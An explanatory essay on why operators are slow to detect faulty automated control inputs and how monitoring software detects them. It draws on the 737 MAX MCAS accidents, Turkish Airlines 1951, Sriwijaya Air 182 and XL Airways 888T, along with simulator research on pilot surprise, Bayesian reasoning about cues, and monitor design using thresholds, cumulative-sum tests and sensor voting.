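The larger error was to treat a quick correction as the end of the problem. The captain of Lion Air 610 usually corrected the input within a few seconds, but after more than five minutes he still had not stopped the fault. When a fault comes back, the relevant time is how long it takes someone to disconnect the source, which the three-second assumption did not help estimate.

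In both crews that used the cutout, the pilot who was not flying recognised the need for it. The Denpasar captain had handed over the controls before he noticed the tail trimming itself, and the first officer suggested the cutout on the Ethiopian flight. On Lion Air 610, the captain was busy holding the aircraft against the force he felt on the column, and the first officer, who was free to diagnose the problem, could not feel that force. KNKT found that the captain never told the first officer how much he was trimming. Three flights prove little, but they suggest that the person who feels a fault should describe it aloud to the person with time to think.

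### Surprise in the simulator

Unlike accident records, simulator experiments can compare how the same pilots respond to expected and unexpected emergencies. Casner and colleagues tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies that matched those in their training. According to a summary by Landman and colleagues, when an event was unexpected, the pilots responded more slowly and had considerable difficulty applying procedures they had learned. Landman's team also notes that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

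Landman designed an experiment to close that gap. The 20 pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, each met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim moved nose-up. In the expected version, the pilots knew the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, they believed they were about to judge a pitch illusion, and the stall began about five seconds before the landmark, while they were rating their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots met the surprise version first, so that practice would not favour either version.

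The researchers scored four parts of the standard recovery:

- switching off the automatic throttle before making large control movements
- lowering the nose before attempting anything else
- lowering it far enough to silence the stick shaker and keep it silent
- helping the movement with nose-down trim

The pilots followed this procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them. Their own ratings and the physiological measurements confirmed that they had been surprised and, to a lesser extent, startled. A startle is the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening, whereas a surprise is a conflict with what the person expected. The two can occur separately, so a slow drift of a control can surprise an operator without startling them.

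The experiment provides only limited evidence about faulty control inputs, because the pilots had to recover from a stall but weren't asked to find its cause. The surprise version also drew their eyes away from the instruments, so surprise alone may explain only part of the difference. That combination of surprise and distraction is realistic for an operator supervising automation, since a fault can occur while the operator is looking away from the relevant display.

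Pilots' response times are a poor guide to how quickly drivers will respond. An airline pilot has practised failures, sits beside a colleague and can usually lose some altitude while responding, while the driver in the lane-keeping example had less than three seconds for the whole response. But identifying the source is often less urgent in a car, because firm steering or braking can correct a swerve whether the driver, the lane-keeping system or a pothole started it. Noticing the failure is the harder problem for a driver whose hands are off the wheel, because if the system gives no warning, the driver must detect the failure mainly from the car's path.

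### When several alerts compete

On all three MAX flights, one bad sensor reading set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two sides' speeds and altitudes disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had included none of these alerts. The NTSB reports that Boeing simply moved the tail at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, so the pilots had only the three cues Boeing was counting on: a turning trim wheel, a heavy column and a sinking nose.

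Extra alerts delay a diagnosis partly because each one takes time to read and interpret. Research cited by the NTSB found that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. On Lion Air 610, the alerts also contradicted the other instruments. The stick shaker warned of a stall while the displays showed a fairly level aircraft at a fairly high speed. Asking a controller for the altitude could not show which instrument was right, because the controller's radar display uses the altitude that the aircraft transmits.

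Alerts can also send a crew to the wrong procedure. The warning about disagreeing speeds led the Lion Air 610 crew to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer read it carefully but could not complete it, because one step requires the pilots to compare their speeds once the aircraft is in trim and stable, and MCAS kept putting the aircraft out of trim. Even if it had been stable, the comparison would probably have misled them, because the two displays differed by about 15 knots and the checklist's threshold was 20.

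Radio calls added to the crew's workload. After the crew reported a flight control problem, the controller gave them eight heading instructions. They did not declare an emergency, which would have given them priority and spared them most of the turns. When investigators recreated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator, the pilots flying the simulator said the calls distracted them and significantly increased their workload.

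The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the failure messages appearing one after another did not help the crew diagnose the blockage or connect it with the right procedure. This suggests that the difficulty isn't unique to Boeing's cockpit.

It is impossible to say how many seconds the alerts added to the diagnosis, because no crew flew the same fault without them. The Denpasar crew found the cutout despite having much the same alerts as Lion Air 610, but it also had a briefing about the replaced sensor and a third pilot to watch the flight path. The evidence supports the claim that competing alerts slow a diagnosis, but not that they fully explain the accidents.

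### Whether training solves the problem

Better-trained pilots might have recognised a runaway stabiliser whatever else was going on. 737 pilots were supposed to know the procedure for it by heart. KNKT attributes part of the difference in how the two Lion Air 610 pilots trimmed the aircraft to training and experience.

Pilots probably find a fault faster when they already know it can occur. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA required the flight manual to describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and direct pilots to the cutout. The Ethiopian crew, flying four months later, used the cutout in about a sixth of the time the Denpasar crew had needed. The crews differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

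General practice is less reliable. Landman's pilots had rehearsed stall recovery shortly before the test, repeating the last exercise until they got it right, which took some of them five attempts. They still followed the procedure less well when the stall surprised them. *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper on the experiment, concludes that predictable training may not be enough to prevent serious lapses. EASA warns that a startled or surprised pilot may discard a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

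A later experiment, reported by PsyPost (2018), tested whether less predictable practice works better. Landman's team trained 20 airline pilots in an unfamiliar aircraft. Ten practised engine and rudder failures in mixed order without being told which was coming, while the other ten practised them in blocks with full warning. The first group took longer to identify failures during practice, but used throttle and airspeed more effectively in a surprise situation. They also understood the failures better in the final test, which combined both kinds.

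The two groups did not differ significantly on a fault that neither had practised, in which the airspeed display slowly fell below the true speed. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result weakens the case that varied training prepares pilots for faults in general. An unpractised false reading is much closer to what the MAX crews faced than a practised fault is.

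The form of practice matters too, though the evidence is mixed. Landman (2023) compared pilots who practised by flying into a stall themselves with pilots who took over from a paused simulation and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, those who had flown into the stall lowered the nose less aggressively but felt under more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Landman concludes that experiencing the build-up is beneficial. The equivalent for faulty control inputs would be to let trainees feel a control move wrongly from the start, instead of handing them an aircraft already in trouble.

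Training can shorten the time a pilot needs to identify a fault, but the tail can keep moving in the meantime. Even the Ethiopian crew's quicker cutout came too late to keep the tail in trim.

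## Why a faulty input can look like normal operation

The trim wheels of a Boeing 737 often turn on ordinary flights when neither pilot has touched a switch. Pilots learn to ignore this because it is nearly always harmless, so even a well-trained crew will struggle to recognise a fault that turns the same wheels.

### When the healthy system makes the same movement

The Speed Trim System, which works when a pilot is flying by hand, usually causes the movement. According to the FAA, it automatically moves the horizontal stabilizer when the aircraft departs from its trimmed airspeed, the speed at which it flies steadily with no force on the column. If the aircraft speeds up, the system trims nose-up, which tends to slow it again, and if the aircraft slows down, the system trims nose-down.

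MCAS is a function within the Speed Trim System and uses the same motor, so a glance at the trim wheels won't show which function is turning them. A pilot who knew about MCAS could have looked at how fast they turned. MCAS tripled the trim rate, according to Satcom Guru, a blog by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme. The direction was also a clue, because the Speed Trim System should trim the nose up as an aircraft gathers speed after take-off, whereas MCAS was pushing it down. That would explain why the captain of the Denpasar flight reported speed trim running in the wrong direction.

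The timing of MCAS's inputs was also misleading. 737 pilots had learned to expect the trim wheel to keep turning during a runaway, and the checklist of the time described it that way. MCAS moved the stabilizer in pulses, so each episode ended as a harmless one would, and the pilot's correction seemed to have worked.

An international panel of regulators, quoted by Satcom Guru, observed that Boeing had also considered several false activations no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the trim after each. The comparison is roughly true of the forces on the column if the crew always trims fully, but it doesn't account for how hard it is to recognise a series of small, separate movements as a single fault.

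It is less certain how much this resemblance delayed the three crews. Only the Denpasar captain is known to have blamed speed trim, and the captain of Lion Air 610 may never have looked at the trim wheels. But pilots had good reason to be in the habit of ignoring the wheels, because, as Lemme writes, the Speed Trim System had been in service for over thirty years without significant trouble.

### When the command fits a false picture of the world

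An automated system can also move a control in a way that would be correct in a different situation. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when its autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, cut the engines to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The aircraft lost speed, stalled and crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

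According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by timing a radio echo, read −8 feet. The system's own checks marked the reading as valid, so engineers call it valid erroneous data. The autothrottle used the left altimeter unless that altimeter was flagged as failed, so it kept using the false height.

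Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles. It does so when four conditions hold:

- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is controlling the aircraft's speed
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor levelling off at one

The false reading satisfied the height condition, and the crew had already extended the flaps. Only the altitude condition was unmet, because the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway at short range without clearing it to descend, so it was above the glide path, the radio beam that marks the correct descent. The crew therefore commanded a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, which satisfied the last condition, and the throttles closed about two seconds later.

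The pilots had good reason to expect idle thrust at that moment, because the aircraft had to descend and slow down at the same time. It appeared to them that the aircraft was responding to their command.

| Seconds after leaving 2,000 feet | What the crew could see | What a normal approach would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The display changes to "RETARD" and the levers go to idle | "MCP SPD" on the display, with low thrust |
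| 60 | The levers stay at idle after the crew extends the flaps fully | Thrust increases soon afterwards |
| 76 | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots | The speed settles at 144 knots |
| 85 | The nose rises past 5 degrees, on its way to 10 | The nose stays lower |
| 90 | The frame around the airspeed turns amber and flashes | The frame stays white |
| 100 | The stick shaker starts | No warning |

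In a study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) points out that "RETARD" stands for two modes. One idles the engines for a planned descent and normally gives way to a mode that protects the aircraft's speed. In the other, retard flare, the autothrottle no longer protects the speed, and it pulls the levers back if a pilot pushes them forward. Dekker thinks a first officer on his 17th training flight was unlikely to remember that the display should have read "MCP SPD". The argument is weaker for the captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737.

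To catch the fault later, the crew had to notice that the levers had not come forward and the display had not changed. Dekker argues that people find it very hard to notice when something doesn't happen, especially when the machine has been doing what they expect. The crew was also working through the landing checklist as the speed fell below 144 knots.

The pilots knew that the left altimeter was faulty. It had set off false warnings about the landing gear, and the captain and the safety pilot, a third pilot observing the flight, had both mentioned it aloud. But they were using the right-hand autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and nothing in Boeing's manuals suggested that the left altimeter still controlled the thrust.

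The Board says the approach from above the glide path masked the fault, and four later flights it describes give this some support. They had similar altimeter faults but were in stable approaches on the glide path, where early idle thrust would have looked out of place. All four crews switched off the autothrottle and landed safely. However, Boeing sent airlines a notice about the accident a week after it happened, so some of these crews may have known what to look for.

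When the stick shaker started on Flight 1951, the thrust levers moved about halfway forward, probably because the first officer pushed them. The captain took over, and within about a second the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew then disconnected the autothrottle but left the levers at idle for several more seconds. The aircraft stalled between 400 and 450 feet above the ground, and recovering from a stall would have taken 500 to 800 feet. In simulator tests, the aircraft recovered when full thrust was applied immediately.

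The Board faults the crew for not monitoring the speed and for not abandoning the approach at 1,000 feet, when the aircraft did not meet the airline's criteria for a stable approach. Dekker objects that telling pilots to watch the automation more closely contradicts decades of research and still lets a single failure cause an accident. He is right about the design, but he underrates the 1,000-foot rule, which the crew could have followed without diagnosing the fault. Idle thrust and an unfinished checklist were enough to require them to abandon the approach, whatever the cause. The captain called out 1,000 feet about 43 seconds before the stick shaker started.

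### When the automation hides a fault by correcting for it

On Flight 1951, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide path as the speed fell, so the flight path looked right while the aircraft approached a stall. Such corrections can hide a fault for much longer if the fault grows slowly.

Let *d* be the strength of a disturbance and *u* the automation's correction, which can't exceed a limit *u*<sub>max</sub>. A well-tuned controller sets *u* equal to *d* for as long as it can. The visible error is

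*e* = *d* − min(*d*, *u*<sub>max</sub>)

The error in the machine's path is zero until the disturbance reaches the limit of what the automation can correct. If that limit is 10 and the disturbance starts at zero and grows by 1 every ten seconds, an operator who watches only the path sees nothing wrong for 100 seconds. By the time an error appears, the automation has no correction left, and an operator who switches it off has to handle the full disturbance at once.

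Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, left Jakarta on 9 January 2021. During the climb, the autothrottle commanded less power, but FlightGlobal reports that only the left thrust lever moved back. The uneven thrust tended to roll the aircraft to the left while the autopilot was trying to turn it right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel further to the right until it could no longer hold the aircraft. The aircraft rolled left and dived into the sea, killing all 62 people on board.

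Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022) quotes the flight data from KNKT's final report. At 07:39:40, the aircraft was banked 15 degrees to the right, as expected in a commanded right turn. But the control wheel was turned about 19 degrees to the right. A steady turn normally needs little wheel once the aircraft has reached its bank angle, so the wheel position was a clearer sign of the fault than the bank angle.

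At this point, a monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle, but it took another 30 seconds to do so, apparently because of a false reading for the spoilers, panels on the wing that help the aircraft roll. By then the aircraft had rolled left and an alert had sounded for excessive bank. The captain had turned the wheel further left, increasing the bank to about 90 degrees. Lemme suggests that the wheel's position had made him think the aircraft was banked too far to the right. If so, the autopilot's correction first hid the fault and then misled the captain about the direction of the bank.

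KNKT blamed the crew's poor monitoring on complacency about the automation and on confirmation bias. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* explains the confirmation bias as believing that the aircraft was turning right as commanded when it was rolling left. KNKT also thought the pilots had enough time to notice the thrust levers moving apart between their seats.

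The aircraft's earlier flights suggest that uneven thrust levers were hard to notice. Recorded data showed seven previous episodes, and in five of them the stuck lever freed itself without either pilot noticing. On 15 March 2020, a first officer noticed only that the aircraft would not turn right. On 7 January 2021, two days before the crash, a crew first noticed that the fuel was out of balance. Pilots in KNKT's simulator tests also overlooked the levers until they checked the engine instruments. Because so many crews missed the same cue, complacency in one cockpit is at best part of the explanation. The captain of Flight 182 had also been the captain on 15 March, so having experienced the fault did not guarantee that a pilot would recognize it.

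Neither of the crews that noticed the problem reported it. The maintenance logs contained 65 reports of autothrottle trouble since 2013, according to the South China Morning Post, but these mainly concerned an autothrottle that would not engage or stay engaged. Engineers often cleaned the connectors, ran the built-in test, and stopped when it showed no faults. A test on the ground may not reproduce the conditions that cause a lever to stick in flight. The Dutch investigators found that pilots had similarly left altimeter errors unreported because they could not reproduce them after landing.

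Any controller that corrects errors by feedback can hide a fault by compensating for it, whether engineers wrote its control rule or training produced it. For example, a lane-keeping system can keep a car straight by steering steadily against the pull of a soft tyre, and the driver may not notice the problem until the system disengages.

### When the automation may know something the operator does not

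When a car brakes suddenly by itself on an apparently clear road, the driver can't tell at once whether it has made a mistake or has just prevented a crash. Its radar or cameras may have detected a hazard that the driver hasn't noticed yet, such as a vehicle slowing sharply two places ahead. If there turns out to have been no hazard, drivers call it phantom braking.

Drivers can infer little about whether automatic emergency braking is faulty from being surprised by it. The system is most useful when the driver has missed something, so genuine interventions tend to be surprising too. The driver has to look for the hazard, which takes time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for two seconds slows the car by 36 kilometres per hour, and a driver close behind may not start to brake until most of that time has passed.

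In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking, mostly at highway speed with driver assistance on, and by May the total had reached 758. The agency also opened a similar inquiry into Honda's Accord and CR-V that February, after 278 complaints. In 2024 it upgraded the Honda inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request.

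The Tesla figure amounts to roughly one complaint per 550 cars, but it is a poor measure of how often the cars braked wrongly. Most drivers never complain to a regulator, and one car may brake wrongly many times. Some complaints may also describe braking for a real hazard that the driver never saw. Investigators need the sensor recordings as well as the driver's account to tell real hazards from false ones. Even with recordings, they may find it hard to explain why a neural network classified a shadow or a bridge as an obstacle.

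### Which cues separate a fault from normal operation

How much a cue should change an operator's mind depends on how often the same cue appears when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

*P*(fault given cue) = *P*(cue if faulty) × *P*(fault) ÷ [*P*(cue if faulty) × *P*(fault) + *P*(cue if healthy) × *P*(healthy)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trim fault occurs on one flight in a million. The trim wheel always turns by itself when the fault is present, and it also does so on 90 per cent of healthy flights. Seeing it turn gives

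0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.9 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0000011

The probability of a fault has risen only from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million, so the pilot is right to ignore the wheel.

Now suppose that the aircraft is flying level at a steady speed and the wheel turns back against the trim the pilot has just applied. This happens on 90 per cent of faulty flights but on only one healthy flight in ten million. The result is

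0.0000009 ÷ (0.0000009 + 0.0000001) = 0.9

Given the same wheel cue, the probability of a fault is now about 90 per cent. Almost all of the difference comes from how rarely a healthy system produces the cue. If healthy aircraft produced it once in a million flights instead of once in ten million, the probability would fall to 47 per cent.

Trim that opposes the pilot is stronger evidence of a fault at a steady speed, because the Speed Trim System responds to changes of speed. While an aircraft accelerates, a healthy system may well trim against the pilot. If it does so on one flight in ten, seeing it happen raises the probability of a fault only to about 9 in a million. The MAX crews encountered the fault during or soon after a climb, when this cue was weakest.

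Repetition can make up for a weak cue. Each reversal during acceleration is nine times as likely with the fault as without it. If the episodes were independent, four of them would raise the probability of a fault to about 0.65 per cent, and seven would raise it to about 83 per cent. They aren't fully independent, because a healthy system that has trimmed against the pilot once may do so again for the same reason. Even so, a pilot learns far more by counting the episodes than by dealing with each one separately.

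An operator can be justified in switching off a system before being nearly certain that it is faulty. Switching off is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*), where *c* is the harm from switching off a healthy system and *L* is the extra harm from leaving a faulty one on. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. The four reversals would already put the probability of a fault above that threshold, while a single turning wheel would leave it far below.

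On Flight 1951, thrust stayed at idle after the speed had fallen to its target, when a working autothrottle would have pushed the levers forward. On Flight 182, the control wheel was held well over in a steady turn. Either cue would have been strong evidence of a fault to a pilot who knew what a working system would have done. The flight path alone could not have revealed either fault at first. For about the first 75 seconds of Flight 1951's descent, the aircraft lost height and speed as the crew intended. Guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display, and an amber warning light came on when the crew set the speed brakes for landing, but these signs came from the altimeter error and did not point to the autothrottle. The only signs that did were the word "RETARD" and, once the flaps were fully out, the idle thrust levers.

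When a car brakes suddenly on its own, the driver may have no way to tell in the first second whether it is a fault or a genuine emergency stop. The two possible mistakes are also closer in severity than in the trim example, since cancelling a genuine emergency stop can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. A driver who can see that the road ahead is empty soon has reason to suspect a false alarm, but in fog or behind a lorry, the braking may be over before the driver gets that view.

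## How machines detect a faulty command

Monitoring software can check many times a second whether a machine is doing what it should, using readings that a driver in fog or a busy pilot never sees. But it makes only the comparisons its designers chose, and like a pilot watching the trim wheel, it has to distinguish faults from the small disagreements that healthy systems produce all the time.

### The basic test

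Engineers call the difference between what a monitor measures and what it expects the residual:

*r* = measured value − expected value

The expected value can come from a second sensor, a second computer doing the same calculation, or a model that predicts how the machine should respond to a command. If a computer commands a valve to open to 40 per cent and the position sensor reads 55 per cent, the residual is 15 percentage points. This comparison is often the only automatic defence against valid erroneous data, which are wrong readings that have passed the sensor's own checks.

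Sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so even a healthy system rarely has a residual of exactly zero. The usual test acts only when the residual is large and stays large:

act if |*r*| > *J* for at least *T* seconds

Raising the threshold *J* or the persistence time *T* reduces false alarms. However, a higher threshold lets larger errors through, and a longer persistence time gives every fault longer to act before the monitor responds.

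The persistence time uses up part of the time available for a correction. In the lane-keeping example from the first section, a correction had to take effect within 2.85 seconds. If a monitor with a persistence time of 0.5 seconds steered the car back automatically, and the car took 0.2 seconds to respond, more than two seconds would remain, compared with 0.65 seconds when the driver makes the correction.

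### Choosing the threshold and the persistence time

Suppose the readings of two healthy angle-of-attack sensors differ by normally distributed noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. These numbers are invented, but Boeing now uses a threshold of 5.5 degrees for disagreement between the sensors on the 737 MAX. About 0.025 per cent of samples would cross that threshold, or about nine an hour at ten samples a second. A monitor that switched off a function at the first crossing would do so on almost every flight.

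Requiring several crossings in a row seems to solve the problem at once:

| Consecutive samples required | False alarms if each sample is independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 9 an hour |
| 2 | about 1 in 460 hours |
| 3 | about 1 in 1.9 million hours |

False alarms would be far more frequent than the last figure suggests, because real noise is correlated in time. When air strikes the fuselage from one side, the two sensors read differently for as long as the sideslip lasts, so a high sample makes another high sample likely. In the example, the residual is above the threshold for 0.9 seconds an hour. If one gust caused all of that, the three-sample rule would produce a false alarm every hour instead of once in two million hours. Engineers therefore need recordings from healthy aircraft, including in turbulence and hard manoeuvres, to set the persistence time.

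A persistence time long enough to ignore gusts also makes moderate faults harder to detect. If one sensor read 4 degrees too high, about 16 per cent of samples would cross the threshold, but ten in a row almost never would. A monitor with a one-second persistence time could therefore miss the error for many flights.

### Adding up small errors

The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, suits small or slowly growing errors better. It keeps a running total:

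*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *r*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

At each sample, the monitor adds the residual *r*<sub>*t*</sub> to a running total *S*<sub>*t*</sub> and subtracts an allowance *k* for normal disagreement. In a healthy system, the total keeps falling back towards zero, but a persistent error larger than *k* makes it climb. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*<sub>*t*</sub> exceeds a limit *h*. A second total, using −*r*<sub>*t*</sub>, catches errors in the other direction.

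Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.01 degrees a second, and the monitor takes one sample a second with *k* = 1 degree and *h* = 20. Without noise, the total would stay at zero for the first 100 seconds. It would then grow at an increasing rate and pass 20 after 163 seconds, when the sensor is wrong by only 1.63 degrees. A simple threshold of 5.5 degrees would take 550 seconds to respond. With the same noise as before, and again assuming independent samples, these values of *k* and *h* would give a false alarm about once in 40,000 hours.

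The test can raise a false alarm when two healthy sensors differ by a small, constant amount. If their readings always differed by 1.2 degrees because of how mechanics had installed them, the total would grow by 0.2 a second and set off the alarm in under two minutes. Engineers therefore have to set the allowance above the largest offset they are willing to accept, and an error that stays below the allowance will never trigger the alarm.

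A monitor could instead measure the usual offset at the start of each flight and subtract it. That would detect a sensor that drifts later, but it would have hidden the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, whose replacement sensor was wrong from the start.

### Two sensors on the 737 MAX

The original MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so it had no second reading to compare. In the redesigned software, each of the two flight control computers receives both readings. The FAA describes the following checks:

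1. An air data unit on each side sends its reading with a label that marks it as valid or not. A broken wire makes the unit withhold the valid label. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor does not.
2. If both readings are valid, MCAS uses them only while they differ by no more than 5.5 degrees.
3. If they differ by more than that for "a specified duration", which the FAA does not disclose, the computer switches off MCAS and the Speed Trim System for the rest of the flight.

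The comparison starts once the crew has retracted the flaps, which is also when MCAS becomes available. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. In the accidents, the sensors differed by far more than this, by 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 on the Ethiopian aircraft.

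The computer switches the functions off because two conflicting readings cannot show which sensor is wrong. If the left sensor reads 26 degrees and the right reads 5, the left might be too high or the right too low. Switching off is acceptable only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with and without the Speed Trim System and MCAS, and found that it met the regulations both ways. A function that the machine can't do without, such as steering in a car with no mechanical link to the wheels, needs a way to keep working when its sensors disagree.

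The crew sees a general caution and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light but doesn't have to act on them. This avoids adding another task when the same bad sensor may already be causing several alerts, as happened on Lion Air 610.

The design allows MCAS more leeway after a broken wire than after a disagreement between sensors. If one reading is no longer labeled valid, MCAS continues on the remaining sensor alone, without a cross-check. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because new limits on MCAS would restrict the movement such a failure caused. The first reason does not cover a single event that damaged both sensors, such as a flock of birds striking the nose, because those failures would not be independent.

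### Choosing the middle value

A sensor whose reading swings back and forth by a few degrees could stay within the 5.5-degree threshold. To stop MCAS from responding to such a reading, Boeing added middle-value selection. At each step, the computer outputs the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output, which starts at zero.

In this invented example, the aircraft's true angle of attack rises from 5 to 8 degrees at the fourth step. The left sensor works correctly, while the right sensor's reading swings 2 degrees above and below the true angle.

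| Step | Left reading | Right reading | Previous output | Middle value | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

For the first three steps, the middle value excludes the swings completely, while the average still contains half of them. At the fourth step, however, the middle-value output lags behind a real change. Middle-value selection with two sensors also cannot replace a third sensor, because the previous output reflects only earlier readings and cannot show which of two steady but different readings is correct.

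### A separate alert for the crew

The displays separately compare the two angle-of-attack readings and show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when they differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds. Before the redesign, the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. For the redesign, the FAA required the message to work on every aircraft.

Both settings are looser than those for MCAS in at least one respect, since a 7-degree disagreement would eventually switch off MCAS but never produce the message. This difference makes sense because switching off MCAS without good cause has little effect on a normal flight, but when the message appears, the crew turns to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which takes time and attention.

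The Lion Air aircraft's sensor was already wrong during take-off, so a working alert would have appeared well before the flaps came up. If the fault had begun only when MCAS first activated, the alert's ten-second delay would have been too long to protect the aircraft from that activation.

### Comparing the commands of two computers

Comparing sensors cannot detect a computer that receives good readings but calculates the wrong command. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by the FAA's independent review board, describes how Boeing came to address this problem. During certification tests in an engineering simulator, a hypothetical failure of a flight control computer's processor and memory emerged as an issue Boeing had to resolve. The board evaluated new monitors for such failures and tested their thresholds in the simulator.

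The main addition compares trim commands between the two flight control computers. One computer, which the FAA calls operational, trims the aircraft while the other stands by. The standby computer calculates what the trim command should be from the same data. Each computer then compares both computers' output commands with its own calculation.

If the commands differ from that calculation for a total of one second, the computer that detected the mismatch takes over the Speed Trim System and signals a separate processor inside the other computer to block the faulty trim commands. If the autopilot was running on the faulty computer, it disconnects with a warning, but the crew may still be able to use it through the healthy one.

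The total is cumulative because the monitor uses a counter that goes up during a mismatch and down during agreement. If a fault produces wrong commands for 0.3 seconds at a time with gaps of 0.1 seconds, a rule requiring one uninterrupted second of mismatch would never trip. A counter that moves equally fast in both directions would gain 0.2 seconds with each cycle and reach a one-second limit after 1.8 seconds. The method resembles the cumulative-sum test and suits faults that come in pulses.

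One second of wrong trim at the rate MCAS uses moves the tail by about a quarter of a degree, compared with 2.3 degrees in the first movement on Lion Air 610. The FAA concludes that safety after such a computer failure no longer depends on the pilots' reaction time.

This monitor would not have prevented either crash, however, because both computers use the same data. A false angle-of-attack reading would produce the same wrong command in each, so the monitor would detect no mismatch. The sensor comparison can detect a false reading, but not a computer's miscalculation.

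Getting the computers to agree also took work. During test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software. To reduce false trips of another monitor, Boeing then had the standby computer use the operational computer's elevator commands directly in its trim calculation. This made the two calculations less independent, since an error in the shared signal would affect both, so Boeing added another monitor to check that signal.

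A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, because it has no visible effect until a fault occurs. Whenever the computers power up and after every landing, the new software tests the switches that block faulty commands. If the monitor trips in flight, a separate light comes on once the aircraft has landed and slowed below 30 knots, in case the faulty computer can't report its own failure.

Boeing also added a check that compares the trim command with the elevator's position. If the two oppose each other by more than a set amount, a second processor blocks the trim command. This automates the cue from the previous section, trim that works against the pilot. The check does not block nose-down trim during a genuine MCAS activation, so it relies on other logic to establish that the activation is genuine.

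### How voting works, and its main assumption

With three sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement and keep operating, either by taking the middle reading or by rejecting a reading that differs from the other two. Designers can apply the same method to the computers themselves. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a design in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter selects a single output, so that two healthy channels override a corrupted one.

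The benefit can be enormous if the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a wrong reading on a flight. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is then about

3 × 0.0001² = 0.00000003

or 3 in 100 million flights. Now suppose that just 1 per cent of sensor failures have a cause that affects a second sensor as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several supposedly independent parts together. Its probability is roughly

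0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million flights, more than thirty times the figure for independent failures. Adding a fourth identical sensor would do little about this, because the same event might affect it too.

#### XL Airways Germany 888T: a wrong majority

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was meant to check the aircraft's condition before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, found that staff had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, holding both at nearly the same angle.

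The two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the flight control computers rejected the third, which was working. Nothing looked wrong in the cruise, since the frozen readings were close to the true angle of attack. They became dangerous when the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check the automatic stall protection. The protection relied on the frozen readings, which did not rise as the aircraft slowed.

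The crew waited for a protection that could not work. The stall warning sounded, but by then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer fully nose-up, which made recovery much harder. The pilots lost control when they applied full thrust. BEA also criticised the crew's decision to carry out the check at about 3,000 feet, which left too little height to recover. However, the protection would have been working if the vote had been correct.

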